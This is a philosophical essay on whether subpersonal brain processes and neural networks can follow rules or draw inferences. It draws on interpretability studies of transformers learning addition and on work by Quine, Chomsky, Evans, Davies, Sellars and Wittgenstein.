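# Can Brain Processes and Neural Networks Follow Rules and Draw Inferences?

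## What it means to say that a process follows a rule or draws an inference

Cognitive scientists explain what people can do partly by saying that their brains do things we ordinarily say people do. On this view, the visual system infers how far away an object is from small differences between the images in the two eyes, and a child's brain works out the grammar of a language from the sentences the child hears. The person is unaware of these inferences and could not state the rules. Researchers now describe neural networks, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, in similar terms. Critics, most of them philosophers, object that only an agent can follow a rule, because only an agent can break it, cite it and accept correction by it. They add that a process does not infer a result merely by causing it. Much of this dispute depends on what "follow a rule" and "infer" mean, and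 a single sum can illustrate the main distinctions.

### Three ways of reaching 125

A woman adds 68 and 57 on paper. She adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 6, 5 and the carried 1 to get 12, which makes the answer 125. If she had written 115, a friend could have told her that she forgot to carry, and she would have seen the mistake and corrected it. A pocket calculator also gives 125, because engineers arranged its circuits so that electrical signals standing for the digits combine as the digits do in addition. If a fault made it display 115, its owner, not the calculator, would call this an error. A neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, gives 125 as well, because a training procedure has adjusted those weights over a very large number of example sums until the answers were correct.

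Behaviour fits a rule when the rule describes it correctly, whatever causes the behaviour. The woman, the calculator and the network all fit the rule for addition. The term comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who called fitting a matter of "true description" in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970) and remarked that falling bodies obey the law of falling bodies in this sense. So even simple objects can fit a rule, and fitting one implies nothing about what goes on inside them.

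A system is guided by a rule when it behaves as it does because the rule is somehow held or encoded in it. This is a testable claim about causes. For example, a calculator might add 68 and 57 one decimal digit at a time, carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. If the connection that passes the carry were cut, it should show 115 instead of 125. A chip that works in pure binary would add 1000100 and 111001. No column contains two ones, so this sum involves no carrying, and the same damage would leave the answer at 125. The rule that children learn at school fits the output of both undamaged machines on every sum, but only the decimal one is guided by anything like it.

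Quine used "guided" more strictly, for people who know a rule and can state it. He found the looser sense in Noam Chomsky's linguistics and distrusted it, because two different grammars may pick out exactly the same sentences, and it is then unclear what could show that a speaker is guided by one rather than the other.

Following a rule in the full sense takes more than either of these, because the person must treat the rule as her standard or as her reason for what she does. The woman does this when she accepts that 115 was a mistake and explains that the middle digit of 125 is 2 because she carried the 1. The calculator does not do this, and it is less clear whether the network does or could, partly because of how it came to add.

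### How a network comes to add

A neural network converts its input into numbers, combines them with its weights in several layers of calculation, and outputs a probability for each symbol that might come next. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Training compares the output with the correct answer, calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced the error, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats this with new examples. A common measure of error is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the correct symbol. With natural logarithms, −log *p* is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99.

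Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, used this measure to train 46 small transformers (the type of network used in today's language models) to add, subtract or do both. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million test questions. They cannot have done this by storing answers, because five-digit numbers alone allow ten billion questions and the networks had only about ten million weights. No one wrote them a rule for carrying. The researchers wrote the training procedure, chose the number of layers and supplied the sums, adding extra examples of long chains of carries after early networks failed on them. The rule of addition did enter the training in one way, because the examples had to come with correct answers.

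Unlike the schoolbook method, the one that Quirke and colleagues found inside the accurate networks runs from left to right. It sorts each pair of digits by its sum: 10 or more always produces a carry, 8 or less never does, and 9 depends on the digits further right. For 68 + 57, the method gives a leading 1 straight away, since 6 and 5 make 11. The units make 15, so they carry 1 to the tens, and the tens digit becomes 2. When the researchers switched the deciding carry signal in four networks they examined closely, only the answer digit that depended on it changed. This is evidence of guidance, of the same kind as cutting a wire in the calculator provides.

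Even the order in which networks acquire such abilities can differ from the order in which people teach them, because networks first learn the procedure that reduces error most easily. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers below 1,000 and tracked each digit of the answer. The networks learned the leading digit first and the units digit last, even when they had to write the units digit first. The researchers attribute this to the statistics of random sums. The hundreds digit of one of the numbers gives some information about the leading digit of the answer, but no single input digit gives any information about the lower digits, which become predictable only in combination with carries. When the researchers replaced the leading digit of the answers with a random one, the networks failed to learn the lower digits at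 all.

A language model is a neural network trained in the same way on text, where the correct answer is whatever word or part of a word came next. Developers usually then train it to answer questions and carry out tasks, and improvements in ability increasingly depend on this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Nobody writes the rules for a language model either. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude, the company's own model, added 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one for the approximate size of the answer and one for its last digit. When researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described carrying the 1. So a system can state a rule and give answers that fit it without being guided by it.

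### Causes and reasons

Suppose a man who cannot add is hit on the head and wakes up convinced that 68 plus 57 is 125. His belief is true, and the blow explains why he has it but does not justify it. A cause of a belief brings it about, while a reason for a belief counts in its favour. *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?* (Moore 2023) discusses a similar case, in which a brain tumour makes a man believe, correctly, that he has a brain tumour, and also that cats and dogs are conspiring against him.

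A person can even have a good reason for a belief but hold it because of something else. Moore describes a juror who hears substantial evidence that the defendant is innocent, remains undecided, and then comes to believe the defendant is innocent because he read in his horoscope that he should see the best in people. The evidence is a reason for his belief, but it is not why he holds it.

Most philosophers who write on the subject accept some version of the view that a person believes for a reason when the reason causes the belief, but causation alone is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* quotes a case of Alvin Plantinga's that shows why. Someone unexpectedly sees Sylvia, believes that he sees her, and is so rattled that he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helped to cause his belief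 about his leg but did not support it at all. Moore therefore requires that the reason cause the belief because it is a good reason. Ru Ye, whose proposal the encyclopedia also reports, requires that the reason cause the belief because the thinker believes that it supports the conclusion.

The same difficulty arises for inference. To infer is to move from premises to a conclusion because the premises support it, or because one takes them to support it. The philosopher Paul Boghossian proposes four conditions to capture what inference requires beyond mere causation. Reliability may not be enough. Moore imagines tarot cards that always lead to true beliefs, and denies that a person who trusted them would believe for a reason, since there is no logical connection between the cards and the conclusion. If Moore is right, getting all but a handful of a million sums correct is not enough for a network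 to have inferred any of the answers.

Moore then argues that no brain process can be the basis of a belief. When a neuron fires, sodium ions enter the cell, its voltage changes and it releases chemicals towards other neurons, and none of this is a premise or supports anything. But he allows that a person's reasons may be realised in such processes. Psychologists who speak of unconscious inference usually mean states with a content, such as an estimate of distance, that ions and membranes happen to make up, rather than the movement of the ions. Moore's remarks about the chemistry do not settle whether states of that kind can support one another. His argument that people can usually retrieve and revise their reasons, whereas nobody has that sort of access to the workings of the brain, bears on these states more directly.

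### Persons and their parts

When we say that the visual system draws inferences, we ascribe to part of a person something that we first understood as an act of the person. The usual vocabulary for this comes from Daniel Dennett's *Content and Consciousness* (1969), which distinguished the level at which we explain people and their activities from "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system". *Personal and Sub-Personal* (Hornsby 2000) recounts his example of pain. Dennett held that once we have said that someone is in pain, that she knows where it hurts and that this made her react as she did, we can add nothing more in the vocabulary of persons. Anyone who wants a different sort of explanation has to turn to the brain.

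The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the subpersonal level with Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's 1974 model of working memory. Someone who adds 68 and 57 in her head has to keep the numbers in mind while she works on them. According to the model, a "phonological loop" stores and rehearses speech-like sounds, here the number words. A "visuo-spatial sketchpad" handles visual information, such as an image of the digits in columns, and a "central executive" coordinates the two and separates relevant information from irrelevant. The person, rather than any single component, does the sum.

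Rehearsing and coordinating still sound like jobs for a small person inside the head, whose abilities would need explaining in turn. Drayson's *The personal/subpersonal distinction* sets out Dennett's reply that the explanation breaks each component down into simpler, less intelligent ones until psychological terms are no longer needed. This ends the regress but leaves open whether words such as "infer" keep their ordinary meaning when applied to the simpler components.

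Philosophers have read the distinction between the personal and subpersonal levels in two incompatible ways. Drayson argues that for Dennett, explanations at both levels were psychological, and they differed in whether they applied to the person or to the person's parts. John McDowell, Hornsby and others took the personal level to be the domain of reasons and the subpersonal level to be the domain of causes. Hornsby therefore denies that the contrast is simply one of whole and part, since a mass of gas has properties that its molecules lack, and nobody supposes that the gas acts for reasons. On her reading, "subpersonal inference" is close to a contradiction in terms, while for Dennett it is a hypothesis about how the parts of a person work. In much of the later debate, people who hold one reading argue against people who hold the other.

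Rupert, in *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, doubts that there is a personal level at all. He has found no case in which scientists gave up a better model of their data because a worse one agreed with philosophical claims about persons. That is a fair point about scientific practice, but the terms "personal" and "subpersonal" remain useful if using them doesn't commit us to a theory. The personal level is then the level at which we describe what a whole person or animal does, thinks or perceives. A subpersonal process occurs in a part of the person or animal and helps to explain what the whole can do.

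### Being about something

A premise has to be about something before it can support anything. The belief that the sky is blue is about the sky. Philosophers call this property *intentionality*, and beliefs and sentences have it as well as intentions. The figure 125 on a calculator's display is about a number, but only because people read it that way. If they used the same marks as a code for a shade of paint, the display would be about paint. Its intentionality is derived, meaning that it depends on someone who uses or interprets the display. Many philosophers hold that a person's thoughts cannot all have derived intentionality, since the interpreter's thoughts would then need a further interpreter, and so on without end.

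A representation is an inner state that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. According to Rupert, defenders of the personal level often compare subpersonal states to the warning lights on a car's dashboard, which merely react to conditions, whereas a belief can misrepresent the world. However, a warning light can also give a false alarm by coming on when nothing is wrong, though the standard that makes the alarm false comes from the people who installed the light and rely on it.

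The carry signal in the networks of Quirke and colleagues is a harder case. It varies with whether a column produces a carry, and later steps depend on it, so when it is wrong, the answer is wrong too. One could argue on these grounds that it represents the carry, or that it is only a convenient intermediate quantity, which counts as right or wrong because the researchers wanted the networks to add.

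### From brains to machines

There are therefore two questions to answer. The first is whether a subpersonal process can follow rules or draw inferences, or can at most fit rules and be guided by them. Boghossian's position is clear from a sentence Rupert quotes in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*: "I reason about what to believe, not a part of my brain". The second is whether the answer to the first settles anything about machines.

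The argument that parts of people cannot infer might not apply to machines, because a machine need not be part of a person. The network that sharpens pictures inside a phone is plainly a component. A language model that converses, uses other programs and corrects its own work over several hours looks more like a whole system with its own components. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* notes that philosophers who reserve the personal level for rational, reflective and responsible agents exclude artificial systems from it. Most cognitive scientists, it adds, use "person" to mean only an individual or cognitive system, and are willing to ascribe competence in a language to an AI. The argument cannot settle whether such a machine infers until its proponents say what the machine would need besides being a whole system. The defence of subpersonal inference does not automatically apply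 to such a machine either. Describing what the phonological loop does is justified because it helps explain what a person can do, and with a language model there may be no person whose abilities need explaining.

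## Unconscious inferences and unspoken grammars, 1867 to 1987

People can do many things without being able to say how, such as seeing roughly how tall a distant figure is or immediately noticing a grammatical mistake in their own language. The main argument for subpersonal rules and inferences is that they would explain such abilities. Scientists first applied this argument to vision and then, about a century later, to language, where Quine asked what evidence could support it.

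### Inferring size from distance

Descartes had something like this idea in 1637. Slezak, in *Linguistic Explanation and ‘Psychological Reality’*, quotes Descartes's proposal that we judge distance from the separation and direction of our eyes, by an act of thought that "implicitly contains a reasoning quite similar to that used by surveyors". A surveyor who knows the length of a baseline and the direction of a landmark from each end can calculate how far away the landmark is. Eyes 6.5 centimetres apart have to turn inwards by a total of about 0.065 radians (just under four degrees) to point at an object one metre away, and by about half as much for an object at two metres. The angle therefore carries information about distance, although we aren't aware of doing trigonometry when we look at something.

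Modern theories descend from the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who argued in 1867 that perception involves unconscious inferences. He reasoned that our nerves register only the effects of objects, and that we arrive at an idea of their cause from these effects. Ludwig and Munroe (2020), in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, quote his remark that such processes are "like inferences" in their outcomes. This is a cautious claim, since different kinds of processes can have similar outcomes. The American psychologist Irvin Rock went further in 1984. He called perception intelligent because he thought it rested on description, inference and problem solving, all rapid, unconscious and nonverbal. In his view, the visual system computes some of what we see from sensory information "using unconsciously known rules".

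Rock's example of such a rule concerns size. A person 1.8 metres tall who stands 10 metres away takes up an angle of about 0.18 radians in the visual field. At 20 metres the angle is only 0.09 radians, and the image on the retina is half as tall, but the person does not appear to have shrunk. Psychologists call this size constancy. For small angles,

size ≈ distance × visual angle,

so 10 × 0.18 and 20 × 0.09 both give 1.8 metres. Emmert's law states that perceived size depends in the same way on perceived distance. Anyone can check this with the afterimage of a bright lamp, which covers a fixed area of the retina but looks larger against a far wall than against a near one.

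The angle alone does not determine the size. An angle of 0.09 radians could come from a 1.8-metre adult 20 metres away or a 90-centimetre child 10 metres away. Once the visual system also has an estimate of the distance, only one size is possible. The size follows from the estimates of angle and distance as a conclusion follows from premises.

Mistakes fit this picture too. In the Ponzo illusion, two bars of equal length lie across a drawing of railway tracks that converge towards the top, and the upper bar looks longer. Both bars take up the same visual angle, but the tracks make the upper one seem further away, and a greater distance multiplied by the same angle gives a greater size. Someone who reasoned correctly from a false belief about distance would make the same error. Even Ludwig and Munroe, who deny that the visual system literally infers anything, allow that talk of inference helps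 researchers predict illusions. They think newer theories, on which the brain calculates probabilities, face the same objections as Rock's.

None of this shows that anything in the brain stores Emmert's law. A circuit that multiplied a voltage set by distance by one set by the angle would produce the same illusion, with perceived sizes that fit the law. So would a long table that listed a size for every pair of values. To find out whether the law guides the visual system, we would need to know how the system combines its estimates of distance and angle.

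### Rules that speakers cannot state

The linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar claim about grammar. English speakers turn "The man who wore black was ill" into "Was the man who wore black ill?" by moving the verb that follows the whole phrase "the man who wore black", rather than the first verb, "wore". Ian Hacking discussed this example in his New York Review of Books review of Chomsky's *Rules and Representations* (1980), along with a subtler one. "Who do you want to meet?" can become "Who do you wanna meet?", but "Who do you want to meet Bill?" sounds odd with "wanna". Chomsky explained this by proposing that a question contains a silent trace where the answer would stand in a statement. In "You want Ann to meet Bill", the name "Ann" stands between "want" and "to". The trace in the corresponding question stands there too, and stops the two words from merging.

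Almost no one who avoids the odd sentence could give this explanation, and parents do not teach it to their children. Chomsky nevertheless said that speakers know the rules of their grammar, and that children are born knowing a universal grammar common to all human languages. When philosophers objected that this was not knowledge, he offered to say that speakers "cognize" the rules instead. He cared less about the word than about his claim that cognizing is a physiological state, which shows in behaviour but cannot be defined in terms of it.

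Hacking explained how a rule could exist in such a state by comparing the brain to a nineteenth-century difference machine, a calculator made of brass and steel. Given the numbers 1, 4, 9 and 16, the machine could work out the differences between neighbours (3, 5 and 7) and then the differences between those (2 and 2). We can write its rule in English, but the machine contains only an arrangement of metal parts. Hacking used the comparison to answer an objection derived from Wittgenstein. If I need a mental rule to apply a spoken one, I would seem to need another rule to apply the mental one, and so on without end. Hacking argued that this regress does not start if the inner rule is not a sentence that anyone has to interpret. But such a rule would guide speakers only as the gears guide the machine, and nobody would be using it as a standard.

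Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who worked closely with psychologists, set out the general argument in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968). Most adults can tie their shoes but would struggle to say how. Fodor imagined a little man in the head who looks up the instructions in a book and calls them out. He thought this story would become a serious hypothesis if the little man's commands were replaced with operations so elementary that the nervous system simply performs them. Suppose someone knows how to do something but cannot explain how, and the best simulation of her behaviour is a machine that does it by running through a certain sequence of operations. Fodor concluded that if a description of that sequence would explain how to do it, she tacitly knows what the description states.

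The best simulation of a person has to match her errors, her timing and the order in which she learns, as well as her successes. Matching successes alone can't reveal her method, because a decimal and a binary calculator give the same answers by different methods. Fodor's argument does explain why her inability to report the rules is no objection to attributing them to her, since her reports were never supposed to be the evidence. Martin Davies, a philosopher who later proposed a test for tacit knowledge, describes this "tacit theory" strategy as one of the dominant paradigms in cognitive science. He notes that its defenders don't require people to have the concepts used to state the theory. A child, for example, can have the rule for "wanna" without the concept of a trace.

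### Two grammars for the same sentences

Quine asked readers to imagine two grammars of English that allow exactly the same infinite set of sentences. One is an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and the other is a streamlined one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the Latin-style grammar and boys at another learn it from Jespersen's, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit what every boy says, but each guides only the boys who studied it. Both also fit the speech of native speakers who never studied either. Quine wanted to know what it could mean to say that one of the two grammars, and not the other, guides these native speakers.

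Quine accepted that speakers must have acquired some systematic habit of building sentences, since they can produce infinitely many. He questioned whether they unconsciously prefer one system of rules to an equivalent one. If every rival to the correct grammar were hopelessly complicated, he argued, linguists could simply choose the simplest grammar that allows the right sentences, and claims about what speakers have in mind would add nothing. Those claims have content only if there are rivals of comparable simplicity, and then we need evidence to choose between them.

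The evidence cannot come from asking which sentences are well formed, because the two grammars agree on all of them. Quine gave the example of a three-part sentence, *ABC*, which one grammar divides into *AB* and *C* and the other into *A* and *BC*. Asking native speakers which division is the real one would not help a linguist who did not know what "real" meant in the question. Quine suggested looking at speakers' dispositions, since they might accept certain transformations of a sentence, or certain inferences from it, and not others.

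Linguists have tests of roughly this sort. "Anna reads books, and so does Ben" is natural English, and "does" stands in for "reads books". This suggests that speakers treat "reads books" as a unit, and gives some reason to divide the sentence after "Anna" rather than after "reads". Chomsky's reply to Quine relied on the variety of such evidence. Because he believed that all children start from the same universal grammar, even facts about Japanese could count against a rule proposed for English. Hacking found an example in Chomsky's debate with the psychologist Jean Piaget. Chomsky had offered a rule to explain why "The man who came to dinner was ill" behaves differently from "The man, who came to dinner, was ill". The rule did not apply to Japanese, which doesn't clearly make this distinction, so something had to be wrong with the rule.

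Chomsky argued that if several grammars fit all the evidence, linguists are in the same position as other scientists. The data never single out one theory in physics either, and physicists still take their best theory to describe something real. On his view, the question of whether grammars really exist is no different in kind from the question of whether electrons do.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the evidence for a grammar is incomplete. Quine had also complained that the claim itself was unclear, and the comparison with physics helps less with that complaint. Physicists can say what an electron is supposed to do. Anyone who claims that one of two equivalent grammars is in the speaker's brain needs to say, similarly, what that grammar does there that the other does not. Hacking made a related point about the history of atomism, which for centuries was only a picture of what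 the world might be like and became a working hypothesis in the nineteenth century, when it began to connect with observations. By his count, universal grammar served as a working hypothesis in this way exactly once in the two books under review, in the argument about Japanese.

Philosophers still disagree about whether Chomsky answered Quine. King (2019), in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that he did, but argues that he did not. Margaret Boden took a similar view to King's in *Mind as Machine*, her history of cognitive science, and Chomsky disputed it in *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*. King prefers the approach of Michael Devitt, who takes grammars to describe the sentences that speakers produce and denies that linguistics is part of psychology. On this view, a grammar could be true of English whatever rules the brain uses to process it. Slezak objects that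 Devitt has misread Chomsky. According to Slezak, when Chomsky says that the mind represents rules, he means that a formal computational theory describes the mind, not that speakers have beliefs whose content is a set of rules.

Saul Kripke posed a different challenge to Chomsky. Drawing on Wittgenstein, he had argued that no fact about a person settles which rule she is following. In *Knowledge of Language* (1986), Chomsky called this the most interesting of the general critiques of his programme. He answered that when we say someone else follows a rule, we are proposing part of an empirical theory about her. A child who says "sleeped" is following a rule for the past tense that adults do not share, and we can discover this as we discover other facts about children. Chomsky thought that a speaker needs no justification in her own case, and that she has no reasons for following the rules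 she does. Her inborn endowment and the sentences she heard as a child put her into a state that includes those rules, and she applies them blindly.

*Meaning Skepticism and Cognitive Science* (1996) notes that Chomsky relies heavily on the mere possibility of an empirical theory, and *'Kriptenstein's' Skeptical Paradox and Chomsky's Reply* judges his reply inadequate. The reply does at least make clear that Chomsky claimed only that speakers' grammar guides them, not that they treat its rules as a standard, since people who apply rules blindly and for no reason do not treat them that way.

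### States that help to produce beliefs

If speakers do not know their grammar as they know their address, we need another way to describe the states that store it. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) proposed calling them subdoxastic (from the Greek *doxa*, belief), meaning that they help to bring about a person's beliefs but are not themselves beliefs. One of his examples comes from experiments by Bela Julesz, who showed people two identical patterns of random black and white dots, one to each eye. They saw no depth. When Julesz shifted a section of one pattern sideways, that section appeared to be in front of or behind the rest. They believed that some dots looked nearer than others but could not say why. Something in their visual systems must have detected the shift, since the random patterns contained no other information about depth.

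Stich argued that such states differ from beliefs in two ways. People can normally report their beliefs, or become conscious of them by attending to them, unless something like repression prevents it. They have no such access to the shift between the two patterns, or to the rules of their grammar. Beliefs also combine freely, so that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, whereas subdoxastic states lead only to a narrow range of conclusions. Suppose that your brain stores a grammatical rule *r*, and that you believe that if *r* is a rule of English, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but a linguist who shares your belief and also believes that *r* is a rule of English probably will, even if she is wrong about *r*.

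The Ponzo illusion shows that isolation can also work in the other direction. Someone who has measured the bars knows that they are equal in length, yet the upper one still looks longer to her. If the visual system draws inferences, it does so without using much of what the person knows.

A state could in principle be consciously accessible but not combine freely with other beliefs, or the reverse. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a later discussion with the same title as Stich's paper, describes a hypothetical person who can consciously judge that a principle of syntax is true, and who believes that its truth would make Chomsky mistaken, but who is not disposed to conclude that he is mistaken. Her state counts as a belief by the test of access but not by the test of combination. Stich's own examples avoid this difficulty because the states involved in grammar and depth perception lack both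 features.

Stich's distinction also affects what we should count as an inference. Gilbert Harman had argued that perceivers infer the positions of objects from the stimulation of their retinas. He assumed that inference relates only beliefs, so he concluded that people in some sense have beliefs about this stimulation. Stich agreed that perception probably involves inference, but he rejected Harman's assumption and suggested that inference can also relate states that are not beliefs. He thought research should settle whether the processes that lead from the retina to a belief resemble ordinary reasoning in important ways, and that it was irrelevant whether psychologists find it natural to call them inferences.

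The dispute is therefore partly empirical, but research cannot establish which resemblances are important. Perception might combine information exactly as a person does when reasoning, without the perceiver ever taking anything to support the result. Stich would probably have called this inference, but Boghossian would not, because he requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion. Stich's standard for representation was equally loose. On his account, a state represents a fact if its causes or effects resemble those of the corresponding belief, and how close the resemblance must be depends on the purposes of the research.

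### A language of a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, returned to Quine's demand for evidence in 1981. He imagined a language with only ten names and ten predicates, which form a hundred sentences such as "John is bald" and "Harry is happy". One theory of the language has a hundred axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. A compositional theory has only 21. Ten give the meanings of the names, ten give the meanings of the predicates, and one specifies that a sentence is true if the thing named has the property the predicate expresses. Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so they are related in the same way as Quine's two grammars, but they are small enough for us to see what would follow if a speaker tacitly knew one of them.

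Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, says such axioms can be read as stating what speakers implicitly believe or as describing their dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean. Evans chose dispositions. Someone who tacitly knows the list has a hundred separate dispositions, one for each sentence, while someone who tacitly knows the compositional theory has one for each word and uses two of them whenever she understands a sentence. Evans insisted that a single inner state must help to cause her understanding of all ten sentences that contain "John", so a regularity in what she does is not enough. Without this requirement, anyone who understood the hundred sentences would tacitly know both theories.

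On Evans's account, the way someone learns new words can be evidence of whether she has a separate state for each word or for each sentence. Suppose a learner has mastered five names and five predicates, and so understands 25 sentences. She then hears a new name with two of the five predicates, in circumstances that make the meaning plain. If she has a state for each word, she should immediately understand the new name with the other three predicates, though she has never heard those sentences, but she should not understand sentences with words she hasn't learned. If she has a separate state for each sentence, there is no reason to expect her to understand those three sentences or any other new ones.

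Loss provides similar evidence. Damage to the state for "John" should remove all ten sentences about him at once, whereas damage to a single entry in a list should leave the other 99 intact. If a speaker lost ten sentences at random, the probability that all ten would contain the same word is less than one in 800 billion. Evans also mentioned experiments in which people hear a click during a sentence and say where it came, since their answers may reveal how they divide the sentence. He thought the most direct evidence would be an explanation of what happens in the brain, which would show whether one state is involved in all ten sentences. Such evidence goes beyond the meanings of the hundred sentences, on which the two theories agree, and so meets Quine's demand.

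Davies made the causal requirement explicit in 1987. If a theory uses one axiom to derive the meanings of several sentences, one state in the speaker must explain her understanding of all of them. *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) calls this the mirror constraint, because the causes must match the structure of the derivations. Cutting the carry wire in a calculator tests for the same kind of match.

Davies also saw that patterns of loss could mislead. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes his example of a speaker whose brain stores the list of a hundred meanings in a ten-by-ten square of memory cells that depend on two types of nutrient. If one type reaches the cells by row and the other by column, a failure in the supply wipes out every sentence with a certain name or a certain predicate. These losses match what the compositional theory predicts, but the speaker has only a list.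 The nutrients affect the cells regardless of what is stored in them.

Davies therefore added a test of revision. Suppose a speaker learns from one or two sentences that "John" now names someone else. If a single state holds the meaning of the name, she should change her understanding of all ten sentences that contain the name. The speaker with the list should change only the entries for the sentences she heard. Revision can even distinguish the 21-axiom theory from a 20-axiom version that builds the principle for combining names and predicates into each predicate's axiom instead of stating it in a general one. If the significance of the combination changed, a speaker with the general axiom could adjust to all ten predicates at once, while a speaker with the 20-axiom version would have to revise them one by one.

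*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* argues that this may not settle the matter, because someone might invent another nutrient-like mechanism that also imitates the pattern of revision. It adds that Davies does not fully explain what makes a process sensitive to information and not merely causal. The doubt about invented mechanisms is fair if the aim is a definition that holds in every imaginable case. It is less serious for research on actual speakers, where each additional pattern rules out some mechanisms and researchers can look directly for an odd one like the nutrients. Crispin Wright objected instead that the matching states might be sensitive only to the form of words, not their meaning. The mirror constraint would then show how a speaker's competence is organised, but not that she tacitly knows what "John" refers to.

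Evans himself denied that tacit knowledge was a kind of belief. A rat that has fallen ill after eating a certain food will avoid it, and we might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. But a person with that belief can also warn her family, give the food to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up resistance. A speaker's tacit grammar is like the rat's aversion because it serves only one purpose, speaking and understanding the language. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that tacit knowledge is not knowledge of any form, since it has no connection with reasons or justification. Ludlow (2011), in *The Philosophy of Generative Linguistics*, says instead that we have the rules of our grammar, and that by having them we come to know some facts about our language.

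## Wittgenstein, Sellars and Kripke on rules and mistakes, 1949 to 1990

Evans and Davies's tests concern what actually happens in a speaker, but a rule also settles what ought to happen. If a woman writes 115 as the sum of 68 and 57, she has made a mistake, however well we can explain why her brain produced that answer. Critics of subpersonal rules usually start from this idea that a rule is a standard. They owe it largely to Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher who asked how anyone could begin to obey rules, and to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asked what connects a rule with the particular things people do. In 1982 Saul Kripke turned Wittgenstein's question into an argument that casts doubt on rule-following by people as much as by machines.

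### How anyone learns a first rule

In *Language, Rules and Behavior* (1949), Sellars distinguished behaviour that merely conforms to a rule (Quine later called this "fitting") from behaviour that occurs because of the rule. In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), he showed that a regress follows if behaviour can occur because of a rule only when someone understands the rule and obeys it. Suppose a child learns English by obeying rules such as "Call red things 'red'". To obey this rule she must first understand it, so she must already know the language her teacher states it in. If she learned that language by obeying rules too, she needed yet another language to understand those rules, and so on without end, so no child could ever start learning a language.

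One way out is to say that speakers merely conform to the rules of their language. Sellars thought this conceded too much, because it does not connect the rules with why people speak as they do. He proposed a third possibility, "pattern-governed" behaviour, which occurs because of a pattern that the creature does not intend. He compared it to the dance with which a honeybee directs other bees to food. Each turn occurs because it belongs to the whole dance, since colonies whose bees danced this way found food and left descendants. But the bee has no conception of the dance and is not trying to get it right.

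People can produce the same effect on purpose. In *Meaning as Functional Classification*, Sellars (1974) described trainers, such as parents, who teach a child to say "This is red" in front of red things. They encourage the response when it is appropriate and discourage it when it is not, until the child gives it reliably. The rule for her response concerns how things ought to be, not what she should do. Similarly, a church clock ought to strike on the hour, but only the person who maintains it can follow an instruction to make it do so. The parents understand the rule and act on it when they train her. The regress stops because the rule can help explain what the child says before she understands the rule. This leaves the question of who trained the first trainers, but the bees show that selection can establish a pattern without a trainer.

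The child later learns to talk about words as well as things, to criticise what other people say, and eventually to criticise and train herself. She follows rules in the full sense only once she can do all of this.

Sellars treated inference the same way. Jones thinks "All men are mortal" and goes on to "So no non-mortals are men". Smith thinks that he is entitled to the first statement, that anyone entitled to it is entitled to the second, and that he may therefore assert the second. According to Sellars, only Jones infers the second statement from the first, while Smith reasons about what he is entitled to say. Sellars did not think that an inference was an action, since nobody can decide to infer something as she can decide to look in the next room. If he was right, a thinker can infer without also thinking that her premises support her conclusion. This makes it harder to defend Boghossian's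 requirement that she take them to support it, at least if taking them to support it is a separate thought.

Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars does not clearly explain the moves and transitions that he calls rule-governed. A related difficulty is determining which pattern governs them, since parents can encourage only a finite number of responses, and any finite set of responses fits many different patterns. Wittgenstein's best-known example illustrates this difficulty.

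### The pupil who writes 1004

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue number series and has passed tests with numbers up to 1000. When his teacher tells him to keep adding 2 beyond 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She protests, and he says he went on in the same way. He naturally understands her order as we would understand an order to add 2 as far as 1000, then 4 as far as 2000, and to raise the step by 2 again after each further thousand. His test answers fit both that rule and the one his teacher meant.

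The teacher can truthfully say that she meant her pupil to write 1002 after 1000. But she didn't think of that step when she gave the order, just as she didn't think of writing 1868 after 1866. Wittgenstein suggests that her claim to have known the step means something like "If you had asked me, I would have said 1002". He compares this to saying that you would have jumped in if someone had fallen into the water. She meant the order without running through all the steps in advance.

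She could rephrase the order, for example by telling the pupil to skip one number each time. But he might take this to mean skipping one number up to 1000 and three after that. Each explanation is another set of signs that he can apply in more than one way. Wittgenstein says that an interpretation "still hangs in the air along with what it interprets". If any action can be interpreted as according with a rule, it can also be interpreted as conflicting with it, and the words "accord" and "conflict" lose their meaning.

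Wittgenstein adds that this paradox rests on a misunderstanding. There must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and people show this grasp when they obey the rule or go against it. Someone who turns left at a signpost is usually reacting as she has learned to, without interpreting it. Wittgenstein considers the objection that this gives only the cause of her behaviour, and answers that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a custom of using them. There could not have been just one occasion in human history when someone followed a rule. Within such a practice, we can ask people to justify what they do, but their reasons soon run out and they go on without any. "I obey the rule blindly", he writes, and Chomsky later used the word "blindly" about speakers and their grammar.

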